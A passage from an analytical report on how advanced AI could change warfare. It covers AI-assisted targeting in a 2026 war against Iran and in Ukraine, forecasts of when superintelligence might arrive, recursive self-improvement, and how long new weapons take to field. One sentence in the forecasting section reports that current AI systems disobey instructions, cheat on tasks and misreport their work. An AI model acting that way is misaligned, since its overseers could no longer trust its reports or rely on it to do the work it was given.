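The physical obstacles are harder to overcome with intelligence. Modern firepower destroys forces that gather in one place, while a dispersed defender can hide, give ground and wear the attacker down. An AGI could find the route through such defences with the fewest losses, but Weisiger expects heavy losses even on that route. Speed doesn't remove the problem, because a drone swarm that overwhelmed one position would become the enemy's most important target. The attacker would have to keep replacing lost drones, so its factories would limit how fast it could fight.

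Weisiger thinks AGI would most plausibly outperform people in cyberwar, but he says it would have no reliable way into computers cut off from outside networks. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, did reach isolated computers at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant, so isolation isn't perfect protection.

Winning battles might also achieve less than the victor hoped. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq and still could not impose the governments it wanted. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine rational leaders attempting a disarming strike against a nuclear-armed state, but he assumes that hiding nuclear weapons remains easier than finding them. People who expect a decisive lead reject that assumption. Weisiger concludes that being first to AGI is worth less than many people suppose, which would weaken the case for preventive war, but this would calm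 a frightened rival only if the rival believed it.

### RAND's four competitions

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) divides war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. The RAND paper gives what it calls a preliminary assessment of how AI would affect each.

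The team models quantity and quality with the Lanchester square law, a model of battles of attrition from the First World War. A side's fighting strength equals the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots across more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives an example in which 300 jets, each nine times as lethal as an opposing drone, fight 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

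AI could make the larger force affordable, because a robotic aircraft needs no cockpit and no pilot training. According to ScienceBlog, China's crewed J-20 costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about two-thirds as much as 300 J-20s. The RAND team therefore expects AI to favour mass, which would be an unwelcome change for the United States, which has spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive weapons.

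The ninefold advantage comes from Germany's Me 262 jet, which in 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The RAND team suggests that nobody is likely to gain a much larger advantage against a sophisticated opponent. But by Aschenbrenner's figures, Iraq lost about a hundred tanks in 1991 for each one the coalition lost. A rival facing a hundredfold advantage in quality would need ten times as many weapons to break even, and a leading country with robot factories might have more weapons as well. The RAND result holds for opponents of roughly similar sophistication, and two countries might no longer be similar if only one had superintelligence.

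The team reaches much the same conclusion as Geist about hiding and finding forces, that AI won't lift the fog of war and may thicken it. Besides running decoys, software could direct troops to move when no satellite is overhead and sometimes reveal real forces to confuse the enemy. This conclusion assumes that neither side has a monopoly on advanced AI. If only the finder had it, the hiding side would have to design its deceptions by hand against a system it might not understand.

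The team expects command to remain a compromise, with senior officers setting objectives and local units deciding how to achieve them. AI could make headquarters much better at planning, but headquarters and front-line units would still each know things the other didn't. Faster communications could narrow this gap, though an enemy would try to jam them.

In cyberwar, the team thinks AI could eventually help defenders more. An attacker now needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, but AI could help programmers write software with far fewer flaws. The AI tools guarding a network would themselves become targets, though. In another RAND publication, *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) is more worried about offence, because AI relieves the shortage of human experts that has done most to limit the strategic effects of cyberattacks. Both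 could be right at different times, because attackers could use AI immediately against old software that governments would need years to replace. Slow adoption would therefore favour the attacker at first.

### What AI did in the war against Iran

The United States probably made the first significant use of large language models in battle during its 2026 campaign against Iran. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), they used AI to combine intelligence from different sources, help rank targets, and build strike packages (the groups of aircraft and weapons assigned to an attack). Scharre adds that commanders often redirected aircraft to new targets in mid-flight.

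Much of this work ran through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. According to an American intelligence official cited by Steckler, the armed forces had previously processed fewer than 100 targets a day. The official said image-recognition software raised that to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's language model Claude raised it to 5,000.

The bombing hit 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, which is only 7 per cent of what the processing rate would allow. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* mentions claims of more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but even that would be only about a fifth of the processing rate. The comparison is rough, because planners reject some targets and prepare others long before a war. But it suggests that once AI had sped up target processing, something else limited the pace of the strikes, such as aircraft, munitions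 or a lack of targets worth hitting. Sceptics would expect such a limit, although 340 a day is still more than three times the old processing rate.

Faster targeting allowed more strikes, but Steckler judges that it neither led to strategic success nor fundamentally changed how America fights, and he compares it to the massive bombing of Vietnam. Iran kept hitting back. Scharre reports that its missiles destroyed an E-3 early-warning aircraft and struck five refuelling aircraft and several radars, while the United States used up about half of its Patriot interceptors.

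This is fair evidence that quicker targeting doesn't win a war by itself. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the AI in Iran helped people with a narrow set of tasks and bombing has often failed to make governments give in. It is also hard to judge how well the AI performed. *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (Sullivan 2026) explains that secrecy and confusion in war hide errors that people would quickly notice in civilian life. Israel's AI systems increased the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, and outsiders still dispute how many of those targets were valid.

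Maven's history supports both sides of the argument. It has been in development since 2017, and Gulf Times' *The integration of AI in US military* describes three task forces that spent several years before the war working on AI for the American command in the Middle East. Yet once Maven was running, one new model increased its output fivefold. Much of the slow work may therefore need doing only once. A force that has already connected its data and trained its staff can swap in a better model much faster than it adopted the first.

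### What AI did in Ukraine

Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000. Most Ukrainian drones are small, and a pilot steers them using an onboard camera. AI helps mainly in the last few hundred metres, where it can keep the drone flying towards the target the pilot chose if jamming breaks the link. Some long-range drones also navigate without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite pictures.

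These tasks are modest, but the gains are large. Steckler cites a 2025 report that found AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian company sells a guidance module for $300. If an ordinary drone costs $500 and 15 per cent reach their targets, the cost per arrival is about $3,300. With the module, each drone costs $800, but if 75 per cent reach their targets, the cost per arrival falls to about $1,070.

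A drone that reaches its target may still miss, and Steckler says precision remains low. Every system needs at least one pilot. In January 2026 the head of a Ukrainian autonomous-drone company called the state of swarming "overstated". A growing number of drones avoid jamming with a much simpler device, a long fibre-optic cable connecting them to the pilot.

AI hasn't given Russia or Ukraine a decisive advantage on land. Both use it, and Russian drones have carried American processors bought through grey-market suppliers. Drones now cause most Russian casualties, but according to Scharre they also make it hard for either side to gather troops for an attack. Ukraine achieved much more at sea, where its drone boats and anti-ship missiles sank 13 Russian ships and damaged dozens in two years of war.

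Ukraine's experience suggests that desperate armed forces adapt quickly, whether or not they have the best AI. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, goes further, claiming that the choices Russia made under constraint worked better in battle than those Western armed forces made with ample resources. If so, an American lead in AI models could matter less than the complacency of the organisation using them.

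### What would count against the slow view

Armed forces can move fast when leaders insist. After US Defense Secretary Robert Gates made armoured vehicles a priority in 2007, the Pentagon fielded 10,000 in about a year and a half. But that followed years of delay, and the vehicles didn't require a new way of fighting. Steckler thinks a total war with a country like China would reduce most, but not all, of his eight barriers. The United States would still need to replace Chinese drone parts, and its forces would have to redesign their training, supply and tactics, perhaps too late to affect the war.

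A government might feel the same urgency without a war if it believed a rival was about to build superintelligence. Steckler says peacetime barriers will be hard to remove quickly without an "existential motivator", and that belief could be one. A frightened government may therefore act faster than the Pentagon has in recent years.

Sullivan argues that military AI is already an exception to the normal-technology pattern, and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say it has "unique dynamics". Armed forces compete with enemies, and when they make mistakes, taxpayers and civilians bear much of the harm. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, and under it, exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI could lose funding.

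Militaries don't always adopt technology quickly, even when they want to. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, launched in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Pentagon now plans to buy 340,000 drones by 2027, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028. Meeting those targets would be good evidence that the old barriers to fast adoption are weakening, especially if units also changed how they fought.

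A state could also threaten a rival's deterrent without spreading AI through its whole armed forces, for example by having a few hundred intelligence analysts use it to search for launchers. Scharre told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and he expects the fastest adoption in cyberwar, which doesn't depend on physical logistics. Theories about how technology spreads through large organisations are a poor guide to small, secret programmes.

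AI might also do much of the organisational work itself. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* recommends replacing the large headquarters staff, a system about 200 years old, with smaller teams whose AI agents combine intelligence and recommend actions. More capable agents might write contracts, connect incompatible software, sort the Army's scattered data and train soldiers individually. In the fitness-test example, if AI did the research instantly and halved the time for everything else, the change would take four years instead of 12.

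Some delays come from disagreement about who should decide. Congress also intervened in the fitness test, and faster drafting would not have made legislators agree. A government could avoid such delays by letting AI make more decisions, but it would first have to trust the AI to make them. The case for slow change would be seriously weakened by evidence that armed forces were handing procurement or planning over to AI and getting good results.

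Slow adoption wouldn't necessarily protect nuclear deterrence, because it delays the defender too. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, quotes former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig's view that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation. But it also describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030. That would produce a century of progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. Even an attacker that took years to field such sensors could threaten those submarines if the navy took longer to adapt its fleet.

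## When superintelligence might arrive

Few published forecasts give a date for superintelligence of any kind. To estimate one, a forecaster has to judge when AI will do research as well as people can, and then how long that AI would take to produce far more capable AI.

### What AI can do in 2026

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take experts seconds. One automated system has generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference.

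According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff at first wrote all their code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used AI agents that write and edit whole files. By May 2026, AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved.

These systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. GPT-6 fails some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. But Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most AI research work within a few years, and cite tentative extrapolations in which it could carry out months-long projects by mid-2028.

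### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It times human experts on each task, gives the same tasks to a model, and estimates the task length at which the model fails half the time. That length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour, however long the model itself takes.

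| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR published the first four figures in January 2026, and a correction in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. *Recursive R&D Atlas*, a website that summarises data from METR and Anthropic, reports that horizons grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in two years. That is a 180-fold increase, or one doubling every 3.2 months. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

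The forecast depends heavily on which of these rates continues. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guesses that AI could replace a company's programmers once it completed year-long tasks 80 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview's 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a working year of about 2,000 hours would take 9.3 more doublings, which would end around May 2029 if each took four months and in late 2031 if each took seven. Kokotajlo's date is earlier than either because he expects the doublings to get faster.

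METR can no longer measure the best models well. When a model completes nearly every task, METR has too few failures to estimate the model's limit. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so it can say that Mythos Preview passed that level but not by how much.

A long horizon is also weak evidence of how well a model would do weapons research. METR's tasks are software problems with clear measures of success, and AI has improved fastest at work of that kind. Chan and colleagues explain that models learn mathematics and coding by trying solutions and immediately checking whether they worked, whereas progress in fields such as biology may depend on slower and less reliable feedback. Testing a submarine sensor is more like biology in this respect, and much of the data is secret. A weapons designer might also need a model to succeed more than 80 per cent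 of the time, and Mythos Preview's horizon at 80 per cent reliability is already less than a fifth of its horizon at 50 per cent.

### How forecasters arrive at their dates

The AI Futures Project first forecasts an "Automated Coder", its name for AI that could replace all of a company's programmers. Until recently, it made this forecast by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Its forecaster Eli Lifland has shown how much the forecast date depends on the assumptions. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months with Lifland's 4.5 months moves Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028. Using Lifland's longer estimate of the required horizon as well moves it to December 2029.

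In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two other methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the forecasters prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers at those companies. Kokotajlo estimates that these programmers now work twice as fast with AI as without it, a gain of 1, and that the gain doubles every five months. He estimates that a twentyfold speed-up, a gain of 19, would mean full automation. On these estimates, the gain would reach 19 after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation around May 2028.

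| Present speed-up | Gain doubles every | Full coding automation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times, as Anthropic staff reported | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 times, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 10 months | early 2030 |
| 1.04 times, roughly his lower bound | 5 months | spring 2030 |

If the gain keeps growing exponentially, a huge disagreement about the present therefore moves the date by less than three years. The staff surveys cover only a few months, though, so they are weak evidence that this growth will continue for years. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they admit they may have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and that governments do not intervene to slow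 it.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) instead of extrapolating a trend. They estimated when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. With this wording, nobody has to rule on whether AGI exists, but respondents have to predict other people's opinions. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that an earlier report had misdescribed answers to a question of this type, and the institute corrected it.

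In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked some AI researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every occupation. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents hadn't thought the question through, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

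In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them, expected "general AI" in October 2032. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, including a long Turing test and assembling a complicated model car. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites an aggregate of forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold that gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2030.

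AI companies are even more optimistic. According to the same post, OpenAI and Anthropic are the boldest and have mentioned 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's stated target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Companies know their unreleased systems better than anyone else, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the institute's panel forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

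The table includes forecasts of when AI will equal top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median forecast at December 2030 and Lifland's at January 2035. In April, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier.

| Source | Date made | Event | Definition | Median |
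|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher | The company's own | March 2028 (a target) |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | More valuable to an AI company than all its human programmers | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland | April 2026 | Automated Coder | As above | Mid-2030 |
| AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Top-expert AI | At least equals top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | About mid-2029 |
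| AI Futures Project, Lifland | April 2026 | Top-expert AI | As above | About mid-2033 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | General AI | Passes a set of tests, including a physical one | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
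| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | As above | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | Does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | Full automation of labour | Could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Different definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. The AI Futures Project's top-expert AI is, if anything, more capable than the institute's AGI, yet Lifland expects it about 17 years earlier than the institute's experts expect AGI. Forecasters also disagree about the next few years, which makes the dispute easier to test. The median expert thought AI would first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Mythos Preview's task length is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which would have to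 double less than one and a half times to reach eight hours. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. The experts' date would be right only if progress slowed to about one doubling every three years.

### The feedback loop from research to superintelligence

An AI that could replace programmers would still fall well short of superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI next matches the "research taste" of the best human researcher, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. It then improves itself until it exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

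How quickly that happens depends on how much AI progress researchers get for their effort. Better AI software can run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers can improve the software again. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues represent the balance between these two effects with *r*, which is roughly how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort.

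Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling its efficiency doubles the number of automated researchers. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes four times as much work. The workforce has only doubled, so the job takes twice as long, and progress fades. If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work and finishes in about 70 per cent of the time. In general, each doubling takes

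2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table assumes that the first takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 10.1 months | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 4.2 months | 3.1 years |
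| 1.9 | 4.3 months | 3.1 months | 2.2 months | 1.7 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times more efficient. The last two rows use the lowest and highest of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, which they derived from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

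The condition that nothing else holds research back is hard to meet. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and if useful experiments must grow with the largest models, limited data suggest that software improvements alone couldn't produce an intelligence explosion. Training a leading model can also take three months or more, and even a million automated researchers might have to wait for the result. Chan and colleagues think AI might overcome both problems, for instance by learning more from small experiments, but they have little direct evidence that it would.

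### Whether the loop is already accelerating

Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Automating a quarter of the work has a modest effect on speed. If the tasks must be done in sequence and AI did its 26 per cent instantly, the rest would still take people 74 per cent of the original time, so the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. With 80 per cent automated it would go five times as fast, and with 95 per cent, 20 times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, and an outsider watching the pace of progress might see little change until automation was nearly complete.

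Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI speeds up AI research before that research is fully automated. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more chips or people if each extra point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared.

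The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading score rises by about 15 points a year. If each point raises research productivity by 9 per cent, a year's progress would multiply productivity by about 3.6, or by about eight if each point raises it by 15 per cent. The 9 per cent figure comes from AI engineers' reports of their own speed, and people can badly misjudge how much a tool helps them. If the engineers overestimate the help, the loop is further from the threshold than it appears.

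Cunningham and his co-authors find that the loop is strengthening, so a result below the threshold in 2026 doesn't rule out an acceleration in 2028. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of them call the estimate a very loose first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

AI may improve only some parts of AI development, which could limit how much it speeds up progress. Suppose two steps in training a model each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, and making that step free would save only another $500,000. Progress would surge and then stall until AI could improve the other step too.

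Cunningham and colleagues describe another possibility, that AI might become superb at making AI more efficient without improving much at work that is harder to check or has less data. Military forecasts are especially likely to be wrong if this happens. An intelligence explosion of this kind would produce AI that was extraordinary at AI research but had little more knowledge than its predecessors of how submarines disturb the water. It might still help with cyber operations, which are more like AI research. A country could therefore reach superhuman ability in one part of military-relevant superintelligence years before the others.

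### How earlier forecasts fared

Recent forecasts of particular AI skills have often been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that in a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent, of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews her predictions from that January, and her forecast for METR's time horizon already looked too low by early March.

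Forecasts of human-level AI have been both too early and too late. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that it would arrive in the late 2020s, which now looks much more plausible than it did then. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate was 2050. A later model by Tom Davidson gave 2040, but it produces dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s when forecasters enter newer figures for chips and algorithms.

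AI progress has been somewhat slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In August 2026 its forecasters raised their estimate of actual progress from 65 per cent of the predicted pace to between 70 and 90 per cent. At that pace superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029, rather than in mid-2029 as the earlier estimate implied. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the forecasters don't think has happened. The forecasters had considered 2027 the most likely year, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 in April 2025, although some newspapers reported the group's later dates as a retreat from a prediction of 2027.

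The forecasters' medians have moved a great deal. Kokotajlo's date for AGI went from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then later to December 2030 in January 2026, and earlier again in April. Lifland's went from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, and to 2035 by the following January. A better model of how AI speeds up research contributed more to that last change than any new observation of AI did. Since improved modelling alone can move a date by years, the difference between medians of 2029 and 2033 is too small to plan around.

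### How likely it is before 2030, in the 2030s or later

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports one of the few surveys to ask directly about superintelligence, conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by 2040–2050 and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Those answers are now too old to be strong evidence. The 2026 panel gave no probability for superintelligence.

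The AI Futures Project does forecast superintelligence, and its figures can be used to calculate a rough minimum probability. In December 2025, Lifland put a 30 per cent chance on superintelligence arriving within a year of the Automated Coder, and 60 per cent on it arriving within three years. Multiplying these by the chance that the coder has arrived gives the figures below. They are minimums because they exclude cases in which superintelligence takes longer than the stated period to follow. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave probabilities for the coder in August 2026.

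| Chance of an Automated Coder | Superintelligence a year later | Superintelligence three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: 50% by mid-2028 | At least 15% by mid-2029 | At least 30% by mid-2031 |
| Lifland: 50% by mid-2030 | At least 15% by mid-2031 | At least 30% by mid-2033 |
| Halstead: 60% by January 2030 | At least 18% by January 2031 | At least 36% by January 2033 |
| Halstead: 80% by January 2035 | At least 24% by January 2036 | At least 48% by January 2038 |

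The calculation applies Lifland's view of the later stages to his colleagues' dates, and assumes that a coder would improve at the same rate whether it arrived early or late. The group has since allowed for the time needed to retrain models, which makes the fastest cases less likely.

The institute's experts are far more cautious. They gave AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it did, a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039. Together these imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, and superintelligence would presumably be less likely still. Halstead's dates, by contrast, imply roughly an even chance or better that superintelligence will have arrived by the end of the 2030s.

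The experts' forecast for task horizons looks badly wrong, which is a good reason to expect AGI sooner than they do. It is a weaker reason to expect superintelligence soon, because superintelligence also depends on a feedback loop that nobody has yet seen become self-sustaining. The chance of superintelligence is perhaps 10 per cent before 2030, with a further 30 or 40 per cent during the 2030s. This estimate falls between those of the two groups, but it is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Military-relevant superintelligence needs fewer abilities than general superintelligence but could still come later, because some of those abilities depend on secret data and physical tests.

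## How long it takes to turn superhuman research into fielded weapons

New American weapons now take more than a decade to enter service, although a few in the 1940s and 1950s took three or four years. If superhuman AI arrived in 2029 but its research did not shorten today's timelines, the hardware it designed would enter service around 2040.

### Crash programmes and ordinary ones

The best figures for ordinary programmes come from the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. It covers 75 major Pentagon programmes, of which 43 have delivered a usable weapon and 17 others have a date for doing so. The table compares them with three mid-20th-century crash programmes.

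| Programme | Formal start | First use or patrol | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corona, the first successful American photographic spy satellite | February 1958 | August 1960 | 2 years 6 months |
| Manhattan Project, the atomic bomb | August 1942 | August 1945 | 3 years |
| Polaris, the first American submarine-launched ballistic missile | December 1956 | November 1960 | 3 years 11 months |
| 43 current programmes that have delivered | Varies | Varies | 11 years on average |
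| 17 current programmes that have not | Varies | Varies | 12 years 5 months expected on average |

GAO measures from a programme's formal start to the point when the first units have the weapon and can operate it. This excludes any earlier research and the years it can take to equip the other units. The averages also exclude programmes with no delivery date. A new control system for GPS satellites had taken more than 13 years and $7 billion when the Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling it in late 2025.

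The crash programmes were faster largely because the government gave them priority and accepted more risk. The Manhattan Project built several kinds of plant for making bomb material before anyone knew which would work. Corona continued through about a dozen failed flights. The Navy got its first Polaris submarine by adding a missile section to an attack submarine already under construction. A government might work this way if it feared a rival, but better AI can't make it give a programme priority or accept more risk.

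These three projects all succeeded, so they overstate how well such projects usually go. The United States also spent about 15 years and $1 billion on a nuclear-powered bomber before Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. The successes also built on earlier work. Physicists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Corona used a rocket that the Air Force had already developed as a missile. Three years is therefore a good result for hardware when the basic science is already known.

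An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear power would need several such programmes at once, and Pimpale thinks a country with a lead in AI could afford them. The United States did something similar in the late 1950s, when it was developing Polaris, Corona and three families of land-based long-range missile at the same time. But it was then spending about a tenth of its national income on defence, roughly three times today's share.

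Much of the delay in ordinary programmes comes from how they are managed rather than from physical limits. GAO blames incentives that lead the Pentagon to sign huge development contracts and spend its budget quickly for fear of losing it. Another cause is starting programmes before their technology is mature. Of 40 programmes that entered a fast track meant to take no more than five years, 18 did this. The F-15EX fighter, which used mature technology, reached full-rate production within five years.

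Superhuman research could help more programmes start with ideas that work. However, GAO generally counts a technology as mature only once a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, so even a brilliant idea would need trials first.

### Which stages AI could shorten

AI would speed up design the most. In November 2025 the Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of design problems. GAO had urged the Navy to check that the design was complete before starting to build the second ship. AI that could finish and check a ship's drawings in weeks would remove much of this problem. Starting production before testing ends, as the crash programmes did, would also be safer because builders would have fewer mistakes to correct later.

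AI would speed up testing less. Computer models can replace some tests, and the United States has maintained its nuclear warheads without a test explosion since 1992. But those models rely on data from about a thousand earlier explosions, and nobody has comparable data for a new kind of sensor. A submarine detector also has to work in both summer and winter water, so testing it through the seasons takes a year even if AI analyses each day's results immediately. Extra prototypes and test ranges would allow more tests in parallel, but building them would also take time.

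Materials and factories limit how fast weapons can be produced. About four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that enriched uranium and made plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. The uranium bomb was complete except for its uranium by early May 1945, but the last piece of uranium wasn't ready until late July, so a faster design wouldn't have made the bomb ready any sooner.

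Launch capacity also limits how quickly weapons can be deployed in space. At 50 per rocket, the 100,000 interceptors in Pimpale's longer scenario would need 2,000 launches, which would take ten years at 200 launches a year. A rocket that could carry 500 would cut that to one year, if it was ready in time.

Deployment depends on people changing how they work. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Pentagon will get the full benefit of cheap drones only if it makes coordinated changes to its doctrine, organisation, training, leadership and facilities. AI could write manuals and run simulated exercises, but crews would still need practice with real equipment.

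Suppose an 11-year programme spends three years each on design, testing and production, and two on deployment. If AI made design instant and changed nothing else, the programme would still take eight years. Matching the Manhattan Project's three years would also require cutting those eight years by more than 60 per cent.

### Whether more thinking can replace experiments

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could probably produce a century of technological progress in a decade despite these obstacles. It uses a standard economic model in which technology improves at the rate

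*g* = *α* × *S*^0.75 / *A*^2.4

where *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *α* is a constant. The power of 0.75 allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 30 times faster. Dividing by *A*^2.4 reflects the tendency of ideas to become harder to find.

In this model, research effort must grow about 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. In the paper's cautious scenario, it grows ten-million-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, which would be enough for more than 300 years of progress.

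Those figures treat thinking as the only input to research. To allow for laboratories, equipment and physical work, the paper also tries

*S* = *C*^0.7 × *P*^0.3

where *C* is thinking and *P* is everything physical. Even if *P* never grew, a thousand times as much thinking would then multiply research effort by 126. But this formula assumes that more thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this formula and close to 0 for things that people need in fixed proportions, such as trucks and drivers.

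The table keeps the paper's weights, holds everything physical constant and changes only the elasticity.

| Increase in thinking | Research effort, elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 million times | 79,000 times | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |

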